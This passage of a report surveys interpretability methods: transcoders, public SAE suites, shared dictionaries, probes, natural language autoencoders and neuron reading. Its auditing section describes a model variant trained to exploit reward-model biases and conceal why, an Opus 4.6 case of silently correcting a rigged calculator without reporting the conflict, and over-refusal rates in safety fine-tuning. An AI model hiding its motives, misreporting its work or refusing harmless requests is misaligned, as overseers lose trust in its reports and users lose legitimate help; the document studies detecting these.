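The Kimi K2 estimate treats each layer as a single MLP, but the model is a mixture of experts, in which a router selects experts for each token and weights their outputs. A transcoder for the whole layer has to reproduce the routing as well as each expert's computation. A small change in the input can bring in a different expert and make the output jump, which is hard to reproduce with a few smoothly varying features.

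Training data is also spread unevenly across experts. Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 128 routed experts in each layer and uses eight of them per token, so an average expert processes one token in sixteen and a rarely chosen one processes far fewer. Researchers may need much more text to learn what every expert does. An attribution graph would also have to hold the router's choices fixed, as it does with attention, so it would not show why the model used a particular expert.

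In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) tested a transcoder that uses the model's router to choose its dictionaries instead of learning to choose them. They gave each expert at layer 15 of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own dictionary of 512 features. When the router selected eight experts, the transcoder used only the eight matching dictionaries and kept up to four active features from each.

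After 10 million training tokens, this transcoder explained 43% of the variance in the experts' weighted outputs. A control with the same number of parameters, which grouped features by the router's ranking of the experts instead of by expert, explained 35%. Shuffling the links between experts and dictionaries for each text reduced the explained variance to 12%. Knowing which expert ran clearly helped, though some of the benefit comes from geometry, because each expert can write to at most a quarter of the dimensions in the residual stream.

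Training the transcoder took 10 to 16% longer than training the control with the same number of parameters, even though the transcoder scores only 4,096 of its 65,536 features for each token, which should have saved computation. Bistras and Johnson did not test whether people could interpret the features or whether the model still worked with the transcoder in place. They covered one layer, with an average of only 625,000 training examples per expert, so the result is better evidence about early learning than about what a full-sized transcoder could achieve.

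At least one open CLT covers a whole mixture-of-experts model. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, which describes open-source tracing software, lists a CLT for gpt-oss-20b but gives no measure of the CLT's quality. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, the model has 21 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion for each token, so it is far smaller than Kimi K2.

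### Cheaper substitutes

A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its output:

ŷ = Dz + b + Wx

W is a d × d matrix, which is small compared with a large dictionary. It handles the part of the MLP's behaviour that a linear map can describe, and the features handle the rest. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) compared skip transcoders with ordinary transcoders and SAEs on models of up to 2 billion parameters. Skip transcoders did less damage to the models' predictions and scored higher on interpretability. Google DeepMind also found that the linear path improved both per-layer transcoders and CLTs.

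The extra path makes a dictionary of a given size more accurate but does not change the number of decoders. It also leaves part of the computation without labelled features, so researchers can follow a link through W exactly but cannot tell from W what the information passing through it means.

Unlike cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), per-layer transcoders do not grow in cost with the square of the number of layers, and researchers can use them with free software. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for drawing attribution graphs on open-weight models, and Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues describe it in a workshop paper, *circuit-tracer* (2025). The per-layer transcoders it supports include sets for Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion. The CLTs it supports are for two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2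 1B, and the larger gpt-oss-20b. A free online GPU with 15 gigabytes of memory is enough to produce a graph for Gemma 2 2B. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a larger study of planning in Qwen3 models, used existing per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features each.

Researchers who choose per-layer transcoders get longer and less complete explanations. For one prompt on Anthropic's 18-layer model, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT. For another prompt, features accounted for 37% of the influence traced from the output back to the prompt with per-layer transcoders, compared with 61% with a CLT. If one feature in a long chain is missing, the researcher can't follow that path any further back. However, longer paths may be closer to what the model does, as the Copenhagen example suggests.

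Some of a transcoder's training also goes into rediscovering the model's own neurons. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features that closely matched a single neuron accounted for 58% of feature activations in the 1B model and 83% in the 27B model. The other features varied more between training runs, so a path traced through them may depend partly on the transcoder's random initialization.

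Covering only selected layers saves the most. Google DeepMind trained crosscoders for every Gemma 3 model on four layers, spread from a quarter to 85% of the way through the network. A crosscoder is a dictionary that describes the residual stream at several layers together. Each feature reads from one of the four layers and helps reconstruct that layer and any later ones among the four, so a crosscoder needs 10 decoders however many layers the model has. A CLT for the 62-layer Gemma 3 27B would need 1,953.

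With a crosscoder, researchers can see that a concept present at layer 16 is still present at layer 31, but the 14 layers between them remain unlabelled. They can suppress the earlier feature and check whether the later one weakens. This shows whether one affects the other, but not the steps involved. That is enough to monitor a known concept or find roughly where it first appears. To explain how the model computed it, they would need transcoders for the layers in between.

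## Released dictionaries and their reuse on other models

Researchers who can't afford to train a dictionary can often download one. Several companies and academic groups have published dictionaries for open-weight models. Anyone who can run one of these models can look up its features or use them to steer it.

### The main public suites

A suite is a set of dictionaries that one team trained in the same way on one model or model family. Four of the main suites cover every layer of at least one model: Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, the Qwen team's Qwen-Scope, and Llama Scope from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University.

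The main releases for larger models come from Goodfire, and each covers one layer. *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* is a dictionary for layer 50 of Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model. *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37* contains two dictionaries for a much larger reasoning model.

| Suite | Models | Version | Layers | Features per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | Base, with some for the 9B chat model | All in 2B and 9B, three in 27B | 16,000 to 1 million |
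| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Base | All | 32,000 and 128,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Base and chat | All | 16,000 and 256,000, with up to 1 million at four layers |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | Base for six, chat for one | All | 32,000 to 128,000 |
| Goodfire, Llama 3.3 | Llama 3.3 70B | Chat | Layer 50 | About 65,000 |
| Goodfire, DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek R1, 671B | Reasoning model | Layer 37 | Two dictionaries, for general reasoning and mathematics |

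The figure for Llama 3.3 70B follows from the file size, which Goodfire lists as 4.3 gigabytes. An encoder and a decoder for 65,536 features and activations of width 8,192 take up that much at four bytes per number.

DeepSeek R1 is the largest model in the table, but Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is more than four times as large. The largest model with a dictionary at every layer is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Kimi K3 has 80 times as many parameters and uses 104 billion per token, compared with about 3 billion for the Qwen model.

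The amount of training text varies too. Gemma Scope used up to 16 billion tokens per dictionary. OpenMOSS later made Llama Scope R1 for a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek R1's answers. According to Neuronpedia, Llama Scope R1 used 400 million tokens of general text and 400 million of mathematical reasoning.

Licences can also limit reuse. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 under CC BY 4.0, which allows any use, including commercial use, as long as the user gives credit. Anyone who downloads Goodfire's Llama dictionaries must accept Meta's licence for the underlying model.

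Individual researchers have filled some of the gaps. Neuronpedia hosts their dictionaries for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, gpt-oss and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. An open model of moderate size can therefore have a dictionary even if no company has published a suite for it.

### What a release saves and what it fixes in advance

Users of a released dictionary do not have to collect activations, train the dictionary or find settings that work. Applying the dictionary also takes little compute. Scoring all 65,000 features of the Llama 3.3 dictionary takes about 1.1 billion operations per token, less than 1% of the 140 billion that running the model takes. Users still need enough hardware to run the model.

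Because DeepSeek R1 is too large for most independent researchers to run, Goodfire also published databases of the passages that activate each feature most strongly. Researchers can use these to study what a feature responds to, but not to see which features a new text activates or to test a feature's label by steering the model.

In return, users accept someone else's decisions about the dictionary, as *Qwen-Scope* illustrates:

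- **Place.** The suite covers only the residual stream and has no transcoders. A user can follow a Chinese-language feature from layer to layer but can't trace how an MLP computed it.
- **Size and sparsity.** For the two mixture-of-experts models, the smaller dictionary always has 50 active features per token and the larger one, with 128,000 features, always has 100. A user who finds a difference between them can't tell whether size or sparsity caused it.
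- **Training text.** If a feature seems to be missing, outsiders can't check whether the concept was missing from Alibaba's in-house text as well.
- **Model version.** No model has dictionaries for both its base and its chat version, so the suite can't show directly what post-training changed.

The best choice of dictionary depends on the task. McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, report that steering works better with small, sparse dictionaries from the middle of the model, while classifying text probably benefits from larger ones near the beginning or end. For most work, Google recommends in *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* dictionaries of 64,000 or 256,000 features, with 30 to 60 active per token. That advice applies to the four layers where Google DeepMind trained many variants. At the other layers, users can choose between only two sizes and two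 levels of sparsity.

A developer may also remove features before release. McGrath and colleagues at Goodfire removed dead features and features they considered harmful, mostly ones related to graphic descriptions of crime. In total, they removed about 3.5% of the dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B and 30% of the one for Llama 3.1 8B. They offered the full versions to safety researchers on request, which matters because someone studying how a model handles criminal requests would want the crime-related features.

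Downloaded dictionaries also remain usable after hosted access ends. Goodfire first offered its Llama features through a demonstration website and an API. It has since deprecated both, according to a notice added in February 2026 to its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Anyone with a copy of the published weights can still use them.

### What the Qwen team did with its dictionaries

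The Qwen team used its dictionaries to classify text, create training data and change how models learn. The simplest application was a detector for toxic text. For each feature, the team measured how much more often it was active in toxic texts than in clean ones:

Δ = P(active | toxic) − P(active | clean)

They selected the few features with the largest difference and flagged any text that activated at least one of them. In English, the best layer reached an F1 score above 0.90 on both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. F1 combines the share of toxic texts a detector finds with the share of flagged texts that are toxic, and a perfect score is 1. The team selected the features using 4,000 example texts, but using a tenth of them gave 99% of the performance. Features selected in English also worked well in Russian and French, but less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic.

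A second experiment used features to find gaps in safety training data. The team took the dictionary for layer 30 of Qwen3-8B and had a language model judge from the labels which features were relevant to safety. They then looked for relevant features that no example in the existing data activated. For each one, they generated new prompts from its label and kept only those that activated it. The new examples covered 99.74% of the target features. The team then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of data:

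| Safety training examples | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 synthetic without feature targets | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 synthetic with feature targets | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

With feature targets, 8,000 examples made the model nearly as accurate at telling harmful requests from harmless ones as 120,000 examples did. The whole improvement came from the model refusing fewer harmless requests. Slightly more harmful requests succeeded than with 8,000 existing examples, although the difference of two percentage points may be chance.

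The team also made the language-mixing repair permanent. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty whenever the feature for a language was unusually active on text in other languages. On the larger of two training sets, Qwen3-1.7B slipped into Chinese in 0.81% of its answers after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.22% after fine-tuning with the penalty. The reduction for Qwen3-8B was smaller, from 0.96% to 0.66%.

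The same approach was unsuitable for endless repetition, another rare fault. The team found features that rose sharply when a model got stuck in a loop. Amplifying them made normal answers repetitive, and suppressing them reduced repetition. However, the features were also active when a user asked the model to repeat a question, so penalizing them could have damaged a useful ability. The team instead amplified them during reinforcement learning to produce repetitive answers for the model to learn to avoid. A label such as "endless repetition" would have fitted the first examples but been too narrow, which is why a released feature needs testing in more than one setting.

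### The cost of labelling

The team selected features for the toxicity detector by their behaviour on example texts, so it needed no labels. The safety experiment required labels, as does browsing a dictionary without knowing what to look for.

In automated labelling, a language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and summarises them in a short description. Researchers can test the description by giving it to a language model along with new passages and asking which ones should activate the feature. According to the news article *Making LLMs Explainable*, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini labelled Gemma Scope's features from the tokens on which each was active.

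The language model's fee grows in proportion to the number of features:

cost = features × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Suppose each feature takes 2,000 input tokens of passages and instructions and 50 output tokens for the label. A million labels would cost $220 with a cheap model that charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, and $6,750 with a stronger model that charges $3 and $15. These prices are assumptions for illustration. Testing the labels could cost several times as much as writing them.

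Qwen-Scope contains 544 dictionaries with about 37 million features in total. At the assumed prices, labelling every feature once would cost about $8,000 with the cheap model and $250,000 with the stronger one. A company could easily pay the lower amount, but a student who needs only one layer would save a lot of money by labelling just that layer, or only the features active on the texts under study.

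Automated feature labels are often poor. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) tested such labels for ordinary SAEs on four small models. One of their measures, clarity, indicates whether a label correctly identifies what activates the feature. Only 4% to 10% of the labels, depending on the model, scored at least 0.9 out of 1. The threshold is demanding and the result covers a single labelling method, but it suggests that researchers should read the underlying passages before relying on a label.

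Neuronpedia makes its feature labels public, so other users don't have to pay to generate them again. Its search covers more than 50 million features and other vectors, and it stores the passages that activate them along with their labels. For example, it lists feature 34001 of Goodfire's Llama 3.3 dictionary as "release of versions and dates", a label generated by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Users who disagree with a label can generate another.

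Not every feature or neuron has a label, however. Neuronpedia's page for feature 44875 of the same dictionary had only a button to request one. The site also lists 1.3 million community explanations for 8.6 million neurons, so at least 85% of those neurons have none.

The passages come from a limited sample. For the Llama 3.3 dictionary, Neuronpedia used 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 1.28 million tokens. A feature active on one token in a million would appear about once, too rarely for a person or a language model to identify a pattern. To collect more examples of rare features, researchers have to run the 70-billion-parameter model.

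Researchers without GPUs can use Neuronpedia to run small tests of a feature's label on a 70-billion-parameter model. Its API accepts up to four prompts of 256 tokens per request and returns the features active on each token. It also lets users steer the model.

### Why a dictionary fits only one model

A dictionary made for one model usually can't process another model's activations, because the vectors have different lengths. When the lengths match, its output is still meaningless. For example, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 both have a width of 7,168, so a Kimi K2 dictionary would run on Kimi K3 without an error, but its labels would not describe what its features responded to.

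The directions a model uses to represent concepts are largely arbitrary. If every vector in a model's residual stream were rotated, and all the weights that read from it or write to it were adjusted to match, the model would produce the same answers, apart from some details of normalisation. But a dictionary trained before the rotation would have the wrong direction for every concept. Similarly, there is no reason to expect two models that start from different random weights to use the same direction for "Chinese text", even if both learn the concept equally well.

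Dictionaries transfer more easily between versions of one model, because post-training starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only slightly. In the experiments on Dream-7B and GPT-4o, SAEs from one version largely worked on another, though performance dropped on a feature that post-training had shaped in the Gemma refusal experiment. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind started each chat dictionary from the finished base dictionary and trained it further on conversations, because its earlier work had found that most features survive post-training. This shortens training and preserves the features' numbering, so researchers can compare a feature before and after post-training.

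Researchers can't simply copy labels from one dictionary to another, even when both were trained on the same version of a model, because a different random starting point often changes more than half of the features. Google DeepMind included extra training runs with different starting points for some of its dictionaries, so users can check whether a feature they rely on appears in all of them.

Each set of public labels is tied to one published dictionary file. If a team retrains the dictionary to improve it, they have to redo much of the labelling, even though the model has not changed.

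### Training one dictionary for several models

In their September 2026 paper on SharedSAE, Ognev and colleagues try to avoid this repetition by training one set of features for several models at once, so that feature 500, for example, means the same thing in each.

The researchers used four base models from different developers: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The models split text into different tokens, so the researchers first found points where all four had processed exactly the same text. At each point, they recorded one activation from every model, about 85% of the way through its layers, which produced about 4 million matched sets.

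Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all of them use the same 32,768 numbered features. For each matched set, the four encoders score every feature. The method then scales each model's scores to the same overall size, adds them up and keeps the 128 features with the highest totals:

active features = TopK( a₁/‖a₁‖ + a₂/‖a₂‖ + a₃/‖a₃‖ + a₄/‖a₄‖ )

Here a₁ to a₄ are the lists of feature scores from the four models. Without the scaling, the model with the largest activations would determine almost every choice. Each decoder then has to rebuild its own model's activation from the shared features, and also from the other models' scores. The second requirement pushes all four models to use each feature for the same thing.

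Using the dictionary would be impractical if it required all four models at once, so in half of the training steps the method selects features using only one randomly chosen model. After training, a researcher can use the dictionary with a single model.

Used this way, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1% for four separate SAEs. The loss was larger for some models when the researchers replaced activations with their reconstructions. For Qwen3, this changed the next-token probabilities about two-thirds more with the shared dictionary than with a separate SAE.

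The features matched across models much better than those of separately trained SAEs, but not completely. When 128 features were selected separately for each model on the same text, the four sets had 59 in common on average. Labels also transferred well. Those that described a feature clearly in at least one model had an average clarity of 0.85 across all four.

The faithfulness score, which measures a feature's influence on the model's output, correlated only weakly between models, at about 0.4, compared with more than 0.9 for clarity. Two models may both have a feature for the same concept, but it may influence next-word prediction differently in each. Labels from one model, unlike steering results, are therefore a good starting point for interpreting another.

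### Attaching a new model to a frozen dictionary

The researchers keep the existing features and labels fixed when they attach a fifth model. They run the new model and the original models on the same text, then train an encoder and decoder for the new model so that its features match those the original models select.

Attaching a new model to the shared dictionary worked well for models of similar size. Ognev and colleagues left out each of the four original models in turn and attached it afterwards. The dictionary then explained about 98% as much variance as the model's own SAE did. For Qwen3.5-2B, which replaces most of its ordinary attention with a different mechanism, the figure was 97%. The chat version of Llama 3.2 1B and Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B did about as well as with their own SAEs. Attaching one of the original four took less than 50 minutes on a single GPU, while training the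 first shared dictionary took about four hours.

Sharing a dictionary saves almost no parameters, because each new model needs its own encoder and decoder, which make up almost all of an SAE. The shared dictionary for four models has 478 million parameters, the same as four separate SAEs. The new model does share the existing feature numbering, so labels and other annotations attached to those numbers carry over. At the assumed prices, automated labels for 32,768 features would cost only $7 to $220, so the more valuable savings are in human checking and in being able to compare models feature by feature.

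The size of the dictionary would also matter for a frontier model, because the dictionary would have no number or label for a feature that none of the small original models had learned. Ognev and colleagues tested only models of up to about 2 billion parameters, on English text, and say alignment at larger scales is untested.

### A small adapter for each model

In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, published in August, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) take a different approach. They translate every model's activations into a common space of 3,072 dimensions and train a single SAE there, instead of giving each model its own feature encoder and decoder.

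Each model needs two adapters, which are matrices that translate into the common space and back. Two small networks, shared by all models, handle the rest of the translation. If Eₐ translates model A's activation h into the common space and D_b translates from there into model B's space, the steps are:

common vector: z = Eₐ(h)

features: SAE(z)

model B's version of the activation: D_b(z)

The researchers trained the system on four models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. It learned to rebuild each model's activation, to predict the other models' activations for the same text, and to place matching texts close together in the common space. They then froze everything except the adapters for new models.

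The SAE has 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time. When two models read the same text, they shared about 24 of their 32 active features. The overlap was the same for OLMo 2 7B, which was added after the SAE was finished.

Attaching a model requires far less training than with SharedSAE. For a model with Kimi K3's width, the two adapters would have about 44 million weights, compared with 470 million for a new encoder and decoder with 32,768 features. Attaching a model also requires little data. After fitting OLMo's adapters on 10,000 matched positions, the researchers found the corresponding text in another model's activations 99.6% of the time, and more data barely helped.

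That test is easier than it sounds, because an activation can lose many details and still be the closest match to the right text. A stricter measure is how much of an activation's variance remains after translation into the common space and back. When models were added later, at least 96.7% of the variance remained for four of them, but only 73.4% for OLMo. Kim and colleagues think this is probably because OLMo's activations have 4,096 numbers and the common space has 3,072. Activations with 7,168 numbers would probably lose more unless the researchers built a larger common space, which would require retraining the whole system.

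Some models also can't be added at all. Before training, the researchers tested whether a simple linear map could match each candidate's activations to those of Llama 3.2 3B. The models they kept scored at least 90%, and the ones they rejected scored 5% or less. The good results therefore apply to models already known to be compatible, and a new frontier model might not be compatible.

### What reuse still requires from the developer

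Both methods begin by recording the new model's activations on chosen text. Only the developer can do this for a closed model, so outside researchers can't use either method if the developer refuses access.

Adapters could make it easier for a developer to agree to provide activations, because fitting them takes relatively little data. Kim and colleagues estimated each model's activation statistics from about 200,000 vectors and fitted its adapters on at most 100,000. At Kimi K3's width and two bytes per number, 200,000 vectors take up 2.9 gigabytes, while the raw activations used to train Goodfire's autoencoder for Kimi K2 Thinking took up 43 terabytes. If the method worked at that scale, a developer could export the data in minutes or fit the adapters itself.

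A one-time export would still not be enough. Outsiders would need the closed model's activations again for every new text they studied, and they would need further permission to steer the model to test a label.

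## Methods that need no trained feature dictionary

Goodfire saved 43 terabytes of activations from Kimi K2 Thinking to train a dictionary, and training the one in the 16-million-feature example would take thousands of GPU-hours. Getting the activations for one text takes only a single pass through the model. Researchers can interpret those activations without a dictionary by training a classifier for one concept, training a language model to describe activations in words, or reading the model's own neurons.

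### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that estimates from an activation whether the text has some property, such as being toxic:

p = σ(w · x + c)

Here x is the activation, w is a learned direction, c is a learned offset, and σ turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers run labelled examples through the model, record an activation from each, and fit w and c by logistic regression.

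Fitting a probe takes very little data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) used at most 1,024 training examples per task in its standard tests. With one activation per example, 1,024 vectors of Kimi K2's width take up about 15 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can fit the probe. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) fitted its probes with scikit-learn, a free software library, while its sparse autoencoder had 512,000 features and was trained on 136 billion tokens of pretraining text and 7.7 billion of fine-tuning text.

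Training SAEs has brought little benefit on detection tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared probes that read up to 128 SAE features with probes on raw activations and other simple baselines. For each of 113 tasks, the researchers picked whichever method looked best. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for only 14 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than when they chose only among the baselines. This may be because having more candidates makes it more likely that one looks best by luck. The result is specific to these conditions, and the researchers expected SAEs to add little when labelled data is plentiful.

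*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) compares a linear probe with single SAE features for detecting large errors in the model's estimate of a particle's direction. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.925, meaning that it ranked a random large-error case above a random other case 92.5% of the time. No single SAE feature passed the paper's tests for this task. The probe had the advantage of using labels and the whole activation, and these results may not hold for language models.

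The Qwen team's toxicity detector also needed labelled texts to select its features, so the team could have trained a probe on the same texts without a dictionary. But training a probe requires labelled examples of a chosen property. Someone who had never thought of language mixing would not have collected any, whereas a dictionary might still contain a Chinese-language feature. A probe can also learn the wrong property. If all the toxic examples are short, it may partly detect short texts. Even an accurate probe, like the classifier in the sycophancy example, shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

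Probing for a known concept with labelled examples takes very little compute or storage. However, fitting and using a probe both require activations from the deployed model, so the access limit remains.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method for questions that nobody has thought to ask in advance. Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) rebuilds an activation from a simpler description, but the description is English text. It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study:

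- The activation verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation of it.
- The activation reconstructor reads only the explanation and predicts the original activation.

Training minimizes the difference between the original activation h and the rebuilt one:

L = ‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

A plain copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a token, so the Anthropic team began with ordinary fine-tuning. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote short summaries of what a model would be tracking at the end of a text snippet. Two copies of the model then trained on pairs of summaries and activations, the verbalizer (AV) to turn activations into text and the reconstructor (AR) to turn text back into activations. After this stage, the reconstructions typically explained 30 to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer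 for explanations that helped the reconstructor recover the activation, while the reconstructor continued to train on those explanations. The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance.

The team used the method on a fault much like Qwen's language mixing. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began and suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the team to look for faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. The Qwen team had used a feature to find what to suppress just before the switch, while the NLA helped trace the fault to the training data.

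#### The auditing test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the variant to act on 47 of these preferences, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the variant, and succeeded if it discovered that the variant knew it was exploiting documented biases in reward models.

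Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that without access to the variant's training data, agents succeeded in 12 to 15% of runs with NLAs and less than 3% without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. The technical paper also reports that NLAs helped in this setting and SAEs did not. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Both tools were trained only on generic text, which did not include the invented study.

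The result is promising, but agents with NLAs still failed at least 85% of the time. When the agents could search the pretraining documents, search alone worked well and NLAs added nothing. The team had placed the NLA at a layer where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. Output from NLAs at a later layer mentioned some of the individual habits but not reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

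#### What the explanations can't establish

NLA explanations often contain false details. For a couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, one explanation included a phrase about wearing a white jacket that wasn't in the text. Researchers can catch such errors by reading the prompt, but they can't check claims about the model's unstated beliefs this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated over several tokens were more likely to be true.

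The verbalizer is a large language model, so it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. By contrast, an SAE feature's score is a simple calculation, and researchers can see exactly which direction in the activation produced it. NLAs also describe one activation at a time and do not show how the model computed that activation.

In another case, Opus 4.6 received a wrong result, 492, from a rigged calculator and reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. The team then used an attribution graph, which requires a dictionary, to confirm that the model had drawn more strongly on its own earlier answer than on the calculator's.

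#### Training cost and access

The reinforcement learning stage of training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on two nodes of eight H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. By the SAE training formula, a dictionary of 131,000 features for one layer of the same model would take about 350 GPU-hours, including the time to run the model, assuming 8 billion training tokens and 400 trillion operations per second on each GPU. Training an NLA therefore takes at least as much compute as training a moderately large dictionary for one layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the cost may be prohibitive for frontier models, although Anthropic has trained an NLA for Opus 4.6.

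NLAs probably relax the storage limit, because generating explanations is too slow for training to use billions of activations. If each of the 16 GPUs had generated 5,000 tokens a second for the whole 1.5 days, a generous assumption, together they would have produced about 21 million explanations of 500 tokens each. Storing a separate activation for each explanation would take about 220 gigabytes.

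Access becomes a tighter limit with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), because both parts of an NLA start as copies of the model. Researchers need the model's weights, or a developer willing to train the copies for them. Anthropic has released training code and trained NLAs for several open models, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration. According to a comment in the forum thread *Natural Language Autoencoders* (instagraham, 2026), the released NLAs cover Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. Researchers can use these without paying for training, but none of the models is at the frontier.

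### Reading neurons directly

Researchers would not need to train a dictionary or a verbalizer if the model's own neurons were easy to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that most neurons are. His earlier work on neurons that seemed to mix unrelated concepts helped establish the opposite view.

One famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share. He attributes most other apparent mixtures of concepts to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron branches out from its original role during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

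Cammarata's main figure for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3.

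#### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

Cammarata contrasts these results with his 2023 project at OpenAI, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, objects that the two figures are not directly comparable. The earlier project studied GPT-2, a much older model, and used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for every neuron. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 explanations (about 0.3%) scored at least 0.8. The share therefore depended heavily on the measure even within that project. The 2026 figure is based on whether each pole in a newer model has one main function.

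Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Because the model is the same, the rise from 1.7% must come from better tools, a looser standard, or both.

Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on how many weak activations researchers count and on what they treat as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that neurons' weaker activations remain mixed supports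 his concern.

Other critics doubt that readable neurons would make a whole model understandable. Nanda told Hindustan Times that a neuron with a clear meaning could still have an unexpected role in combination with others. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings is currently understood.

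#### The November follow-up studies

Four later studies tested parts of the claim. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. Each neuron adds a fixed vector scaled by its activation. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B seemed to mix unrelated concepts because it responded to both a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it promoted the word "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. But individual facts were usually spread over many neurons.

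Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), measured how many neurons a model needs for each token. According to a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the main result was that keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts and setting the rest to zero raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The Qwen team's dictionaries use 50 or 100 active features per layer, so interpreting neurons instead means examining several times as many units.

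The reply then allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models of up to 35 billion parameters. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token. Explaining one token may therefore take more work as models grow, even if each neuron has a clear meaning.

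In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Without labelled examples, neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search but usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Comparing each neuron before and after fine-tuning also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

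#### What reading neurons saves

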